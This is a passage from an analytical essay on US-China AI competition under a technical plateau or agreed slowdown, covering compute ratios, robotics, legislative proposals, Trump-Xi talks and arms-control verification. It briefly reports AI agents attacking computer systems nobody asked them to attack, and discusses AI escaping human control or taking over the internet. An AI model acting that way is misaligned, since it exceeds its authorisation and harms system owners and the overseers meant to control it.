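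Manufacturing is the main obstacle. Export controls stop Chinese chipmakers from buying the machines that print the finest circuits, so they print each layer several times with older machines, which raises costs and ruins more chips. The leading chipmakers still hope to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the machine they can't buy, but commercial use is probably years away.

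A plateau would make this effort easier to plan because the models that Chinese chips had to run would stop changing. The settled battleship design made planning easier for Tirpitz in the same way. Older chips would also go out of date more slowly, so a country that was behind could accumulate them.

The number of AI agents that each country could run at once would depend on how it divided its compute between research and running models. In Parrack's example, China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If each spends half a unit on research, the United States has 8.5 units left to run models and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. At a plateau, both would have less reason to spend compute on research. If both used all their compute to run models, the ratio would fall to 9 to 1.

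A country may not be able to direct all the compute it has. American compute belongs to competing companies, and Parrack considers the possibility that China could pool its supply while the United States could not. Cheaper models also let a country do more with a small supply. AISI paid about $85 to run a long hacking test with Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated that the same test would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

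### Factories and drones

China has prepared better for a competition to put AI to use than for a race to build the best model. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers are more interested in using AI throughout the economy than in human-level AI. National programmes promote AI in manufacturing, health care, research and public services. A plateau would therefore disrupt China's plans less than those of American companies that expect rapid progress to continue.

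China's main advantage is in machines. It accounts for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots, according to Graylin, and one company, Unitree, said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Waymo and Tesla lead in self-driving technology, and American laboratories build excellent software for robots, but Chan thinks they may struggle to match China's production. The supply chain for robots overlaps with those for electric cars, phones and batteries, where China is already strong.

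Drones need many of the same parts, so this industrial base could matter in a war. The Pentagon has requested a huge increase in funding for autonomous weapons, which suggests that it expects the number of weapons to matter. Drones also improve and spread without the best AI. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite drone attacks by Mexican drug cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Most of what has spread so far is human skill at using drones. Kempkey and colleagues expect smaller wars to speed up military competition in AI, because armies can test new systems in them and others can copy what works. Armies would keep learning from these wars even if AI models stopped improving.

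### Armies and networks

Both militaries already want to adopt AI faster. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set a goal of fielding new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, far faster than its approval process has usually allowed. The Chinese armed forces describe their goal as "intelligentised" warfare, and SCSP found documented cases of the Chinese state using models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Graylin thinks Chinese agencies face far fewer testing delays, partly because the government reviews models before their public release. China publishes too little about its military systems for outsiders to confirm that its forces adopt AI faster as a result.

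A plateau would give slow institutions time to catch up. If an army took a year to approve a model, the model would still be among the best when it was approved. The advantage would go to the side that trained its officers better and connected AI to more of its weapons and sensors. Such preparations are hard for a rival to count, as the mobilisation plans of 1914 were.

Hacking could become less one-sided. One of AISI's simulated networks requires 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and in July a Chinese open model got as far on it as an American model released less than seven months earlier. At a plateau, both countries would eventually have equally good tools for finding software flaws, and defenders could then repair many of the flaws those tools can find. Parrack argues that the United States could use its surplus compute to run several AI defenders for every Chinese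 attacker. But because an attacker needs only one way in, a hospital or water company that cannot install repairs quickly would still be vulnerable.

### Customers abroad

Chinese models have spread quickly because many are free to download. Chan reports that they have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, and developers from Japan to Africa build on Chinese models. American companies earn far more from their models, which are mostly available only to paying customers.

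Price would matter more once quality stopped improving, which should favour the Chinese approach, but the largest Chinese models are no longer especially cheap. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens (pieces of text) for K3, more than some versions of the leading American models cost. McGuire also notes that almost all the chips able to run K3 come from American companies. If foreign governments choose suppliers mainly on whether they can provide enough computing power, the United States has the advantage for now.

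### Why a plateau might calm the competition

A plateau could calm the rivalry by lowering the stakes, since a small lead in AI would no longer seem likely to become decisive. A country could recover from losing a market or using AI badly for a few years, but not from losing a war. Competition over factories and customers can also benefit both sides, since a hospital in one country loses nothing when a hospital in the other uses the same model.

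Export controls would also be harder to justify on their original grounds. They have slowed Chinese AI by making it harder to train the best models, which would no longer matter once China had equally good ones. Chan believes the controls have also already pushed China to build its own chip industry. But they would still limit how many models China could run. An American government that counted AI agents the way earlier governments counted missiles might want to keep the controls for that reason, and Beijing would still have as much reason to resent them.

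Falling investment could cool the competition as well. Much of the spending on data centres is based on the expectation of better models, and companies would have less reason to train larger ones if the results barely improved. But they could use the same data centres to serve customers, so the fall in total spending would depend on whether people and businesses found enough uses for models of the existing quality. The closest precedent, the American pause in adding missile launchers, is only partly encouraging, because the Soviet Union kept building to catch up, as China could with chips.

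### If the money ran out first

A financial crash could stop American progress before the technology reached any limit, and it might help China. Chatham House describes a scenario in which investors lose patience and American AI companies dismiss skilled staff and raise prices, then concentrate on wealthy customers and government contracts. Chinese suppliers offer cheaper models to the rest of the world, often along with other digital infrastructure, and customers find it costly to switch back.

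Distillation could contribute to such a crash. McGuire worries that American companies will be unable to justify spending billions on models that rivals can copy for almost nothing. If so, distillation would slow the American companies down, whatever its effect on their rivals.

China would have some protection because its AI industry draws on state investment and subsidies as well as private capital. In the spring of 2026, the government had a new $138 billion fund for ventures in robotics and other technologies. If Chinese developers kept gaining one ECI point a month while American ones stood still, they would draw level in about five months and be seven points ahead after a year. A true technical plateau would not allow China to overtake the United States in quality like this. Being overtaken would probably also alarm Washington into funding AI research itself.

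China might not gain so much. Chinese start-ups have much less capital than their American rivals, and a worldwide downturn would reduce demand for Chinese exports. American data centres would still exist after their owners went bankrupt, and new owners could buy them cheaply, so the United States would keep most of its lead in compute.

A crash could nevertheless make the competition more military. Chatham House expects struggling American companies to seek defence work, because the government would be their most reliable customer. The Pentagon had already awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. Total spending on AI might then fall while a larger share of it went into intelligence analysis and autonomous weapons. Chinese planners could not tell from the fall in spending whether the United States was scaling back AI or preparing to use it in war.

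## Would a slowdown chosen by governments work differently from a technical limit?

A technical limit would stop every AI developer at about the same level, whether or not they trusted one another. A slowdown chosen by governments would last only as long as each country kept to it and believed the others did too, and its terms would determine who stayed ahead. By December 2026 no government had adopted one, though the heads of leading AI companies, many of their employees and some members of Congress had proposed ways to slow AI development or prepare to slow it.

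### The terms decide who stays ahead

Suppose the best American model is five points ahead of the best Chinese one on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly the gap in mid-2026, and each country normally gains one point a month. Different kinds of slowdown would then have very different effects on the American lead.

| Arrangement | The gap between the two countries |
|---|---|
| No limit | Stays at 5 points, or 5 months of Chinese progress |
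| Both stop where they are | Stays at 5 points for as long as the freeze lasts |
| Both halve their pace | Stays at 5 points, which is now 10 months of Chinese progress |
| Only the United States halves its pace | Closes after 10 months |
| Neither may exceed the current American level | Closes after 5 months |

Only the last arrangement resembles a technical limit, because China could keep improving until it reached the ceiling. Halving both countries' pace would double the American lead, measured in time, even though it sounds even-handed.

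An agreed slowdown also differs from a technical limit because either government could order its developers to resume. A government that expected its rival to do so would have a reason to resume first.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. They thought AI research might soon be automated, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. No company or country wanted to slow down alone, so the signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. They did not ask for the slowdown itself.

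Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive called for the slowdown itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

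1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Under the plan, companies could keep training new models, but Amodei wanted them to take enough time to make each one safe. He thought that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. But in a passage on China, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he argued that democracies slowing down alone can give up no more than their lead.

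These two positions are hard to combine. A delay of one or two years is longer than a lead of about five months, so the plan needs either China's cooperation or a longer American lead. This gives Amodei a reason to want the tighter controls on chip exports to China that he has also called for.

In November, Amodei (2026) followed with principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, while still calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, companies would assess the risks of their internal models as well as those they sell, and the government could block a training run, not just a release. A "speed limit" on AI that builds better AI would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help develop the next one. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version.

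Amodei had considered capping the compute that companies use for research, but he now prefers to block models that pass a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards. A company could go further once its safeguards improved, so the limit would not be fixed. If the leading company were also ahead in safety, it would pass each threshold first and keep its lead.

OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal on the same day. Parekh reports that they want shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and that companies would raise those limits only after proving their safeguards. They propose no government role and no means of enforcement. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September.

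Several members of Congress have gone further than the companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. A fourth, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence.

| Proposal | How it would slow AI |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The regulator could block dangerous models, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
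| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Would pause advanced AI development as well as banning superintelligence |

None of these was law in early December, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. The MONITOR Act would mainly delay model releases, so a company could keep improving a model it used only internally. All four would leave Chinese developers free to continue, so by themselves they would produce the fourth arrangement in the first table, in which the United States slows down alone.

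### The opposition in Washington

The main American objection to a slowdown is the risk of losing ground to China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge over China, and that he thought AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to be held responsible for what they build but also insisted on staying ahead of China.

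Trump took a similar view when he met the heads of AI companies at the White House on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises his terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Six companies signed a voluntary accord that day covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

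The November essay was received little better. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill must still survive a presidential veto. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes the need to avoid a veto will lead to lighter rules.

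Other critics distrust the companies but don't want them to go faster. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of Amodei's proposals but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Another objection is that there may be less to slow down than the companies believe. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, accusing them of joining a "hype train" about self-improving AI.

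The objection about China is strong against a long slowdown by the United States alone. It is much weaker against a delay of a few weeks, which would use up only part of the American lead. It does not apply to an agreement that China keeps, so much depends on whether China would want such an agreement.

### How China read the debate

China's Foreign Ministry answered the calls for a slowdown in September without accepting or rejecting one. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for "open and inclusive development of AI" and said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper global rules for AI.

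Qi reports that experts quoted by the state-run Global Times saw no real conflict between American companies that wanted to slow down and officials who did not. In their view, both wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thought American companies had become nervous as Chinese models improved. He predicted that no company would slow down, because each wanted only the others to do so.

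*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an essay by Edemilson Paraná in another state publication, Beijing Review, was more conciliatory. Paraná describes a security dilemma in which American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and Washington then sees Chinese advances as a reason for more restrictions. Paraná recommends talks about accidents, misuse and human control, not a limit on capability.

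German officials had similar suspicions before 1914, when Britain proposed a naval "holiday" that would have preserved its lead in battleships. Chinese readers have some grounds for the comparison, because Amodei wrote that the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown, and Mowshowitz lists three bills Amodei supports that would restrict China's access to chips. If both countries slowed down while only China faced export controls, China could reasonably expect to fall further behind.

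But the comparison fails in other respects. The British government made most of the naval proposals, whereas the American government has rejected a slowdown. Trump and Johnson oppose one because they expect it to weaken the American lead. They would have a strong reason to support it if they believed it would lock that lead in.

An AI system that escaped human control could harm the country that built it as well as its rivals, whereas a British battleship did not threaten Britain. China could therefore gain from a slowdown even if it stayed in second place, while Germany had nothing to gain from a naval holiday that left it there. OpenAI's pause in training, if it happened as the company described, is a small counterexample to Ma's prediction.

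So the Chinese suspicion is reasonable about Amodei's terms but mistaken about American policy as a whole. A better test of American motives would be whether Washington offered a fixed ceiling at which China could draw level, the last arrangement in the first table. Britain failed a similar test in 1908, when Fisher refused to discuss limits on ship size that would have helped Germany catch up. Nobody in Washington has proposed such a ceiling for AI.

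### Paying China to slow down

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the same problem. It argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to "throttle" China to get a deal that binds both countries. The subtitle calls this exchange "Trade Throttling for Pacing".

The plan depends on what China expects to happen if it refuses. If China can keep racing and has a fair chance of catching up, it will prefer that to a deal that leaves it behind. Accepting becomes more attractive if the deal is mutual and if China faces a credible threat to hold back its progress should it refuse. The obvious ways to hold it back are tighter controls on chips and on access to American models, though American companies would lose customers under either.

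The threat has three weaknesses. The United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, so China may doubt that it would follow through. China is also building its own chip industry, so the threat will probably weaken over time. Most importantly, the threat works only if China believes that throttling would stop if it agreed. Amodei wants to hold "the line on export controls" while talks continue, but controls that the United States would keep in any case give China no reason to make a deal.

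Throttling could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects for fear of running out of time. A threat to hold China back permanently could create the same fear. Shrinking access to industrial resources had a similar effect on Japan before 1941, though China's economy is much stronger than Japan's was.

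### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington on 23–25 September and in Shenzhen in November, but neither meeting produced a limit on AI capability. The firmest result was a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. The White House announced it in a statement, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Beijing did not comment at first, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments had announced the channel by the next day.

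The evidence for the November results comes mostly from what officials said afterwards. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) gives Trump's and China's accounts of the talks, and Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) gives Bessent's.

| Meeting | Point of agreement | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| September | A channel for AI incidents | Announcements by both governments |
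| September | Faster work on military crisis communications | Announcements by both governments |
| September | Using the term "super intelligence" | White House statement |
| September | Preventing the misuse of AI together | Chinese account |
| November | "Joint guardrails" for AI | Trump's remarks, without details |
| November | Keeping AI "always under human control" | Chinese account |
| November | Human involvement in all military decisions made with AI | Bessent's remarks, but no written statement |

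The promise about military decisions could matter most, but it is also one of the hardest to rely on. Without a written text, the two countries can disagree about what it covers. If an officer approves hundreds of targets suggested by AI, spending a few seconds on each, that might count as human involvement under one reading but not under another.

These modest results fit the argument in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that Washington fears slowing down would let China catch up, while Beijing fears it would leave China further behind. The paper argues that the two countries can still cooperate on containing AI accidents without slowing down or trusting each other, because a cyberattack by runaway agents could spread through software that both use. An incident channel helps with this but gives neither country any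 assurance about what the other is building.

### What inspectors could check

Arms control has usually depended on what inspectors can measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable way to detect in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Researchers can examine a model's internals, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

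Inspectors would therefore find it easier to check the equipment AI needs, starting with advanced chips, which only a few factories can make. But smuggling already makes chips hard to track, and China would have to open its own chip factories to inspection.

Large data centres are hard to hide, but inspectors would need access to the site or trustworthy records from the chips to check for a forbidden training run. Training a large model has traditionally meant linking thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, which looks different from serving customers. But some newer training consists largely of having a model attempt problems over and over, which looks much more like ordinary use.

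The largest gap is in algorithms. Researchers can find a better training method using a modest number of chips, and satellites can't detect that research. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling about sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a forbidden model becomes easier to train in secret every year. Suppose training it takes 100,000 chips when the agreement begins, and each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

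| Time since the agreement began | Chips needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |
| 1 year | 17,000 | 23 megawatts |
| 2 years | 2,800 | 4 megawatts |
| 3 years | 460 | 0.6 megawatts |

At the start, the project would need as much electricity as a small city. Three years later, it would fit in an ordinary office building. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly under an agreement, because researchers could not test their ideas on the largest models. Even so, a compute limit would have to become stricter over time to keep the same effect.

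A limit on capability would avoid this problem because it would apply regardless of how much compute a developer had used. But enforcing it would require testing models, and neither government could test a model the other had concealed. Amodei's evaluators could check American companies for the American government, much as bank examiners work inside banks. China is unlikely to give American evaluators that access, or to receive it from American companies. Even with access, inspectors could not rule out that someone had copied a model and was running it elsewhere.

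Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control. They point to confidence-building measures, such as openness about military research, which reduce risk without setting limits. They also note that AI changes so quickly that negotiators' work may be out of date before they finish. A slowdown would ease that problem and a technical plateau would ease it more, but limits on AI would be least needed once progress had stopped.

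### Where the competition would move

Competition would move to whatever an agreement did not limit, as it did after the naval treaties and SALT I. If governments limited training compute, developers would put more effort into algorithms and data. If they limited capability, the two countries would compete over much the same things as they would at a technical plateau, such as the number of AI agents they could run.

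A limit chosen by governments would give laboratories a strong reason to compete in stockpiling chips and ideas for the next big model, because the agreement might end. They would gain little from doing so at a technical plateau. Suppose that efficiency improved sixfold a year during a two-year agreement, and that a country also doubled its chips each year. When the agreement ended, the country's first large training run could have the effect of 144 times as much compute as its last one before the agreement. Such a sudden jump could make a lead look decisive. Japan did something similar when it left the naval treaties and quickly began building battleships twice the permitted size.

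Each government would also worry about how close the other was to such a jump. Companies in a race release new models every few months, so rivals can judge their progress fairly well. Under an agreement, the most advanced work would be hidden or unfinished, and intelligence agencies would have to estimate what the other country could build if it chose to. They could easily overestimate this, as American analysts did with Soviet bombers and missiles.
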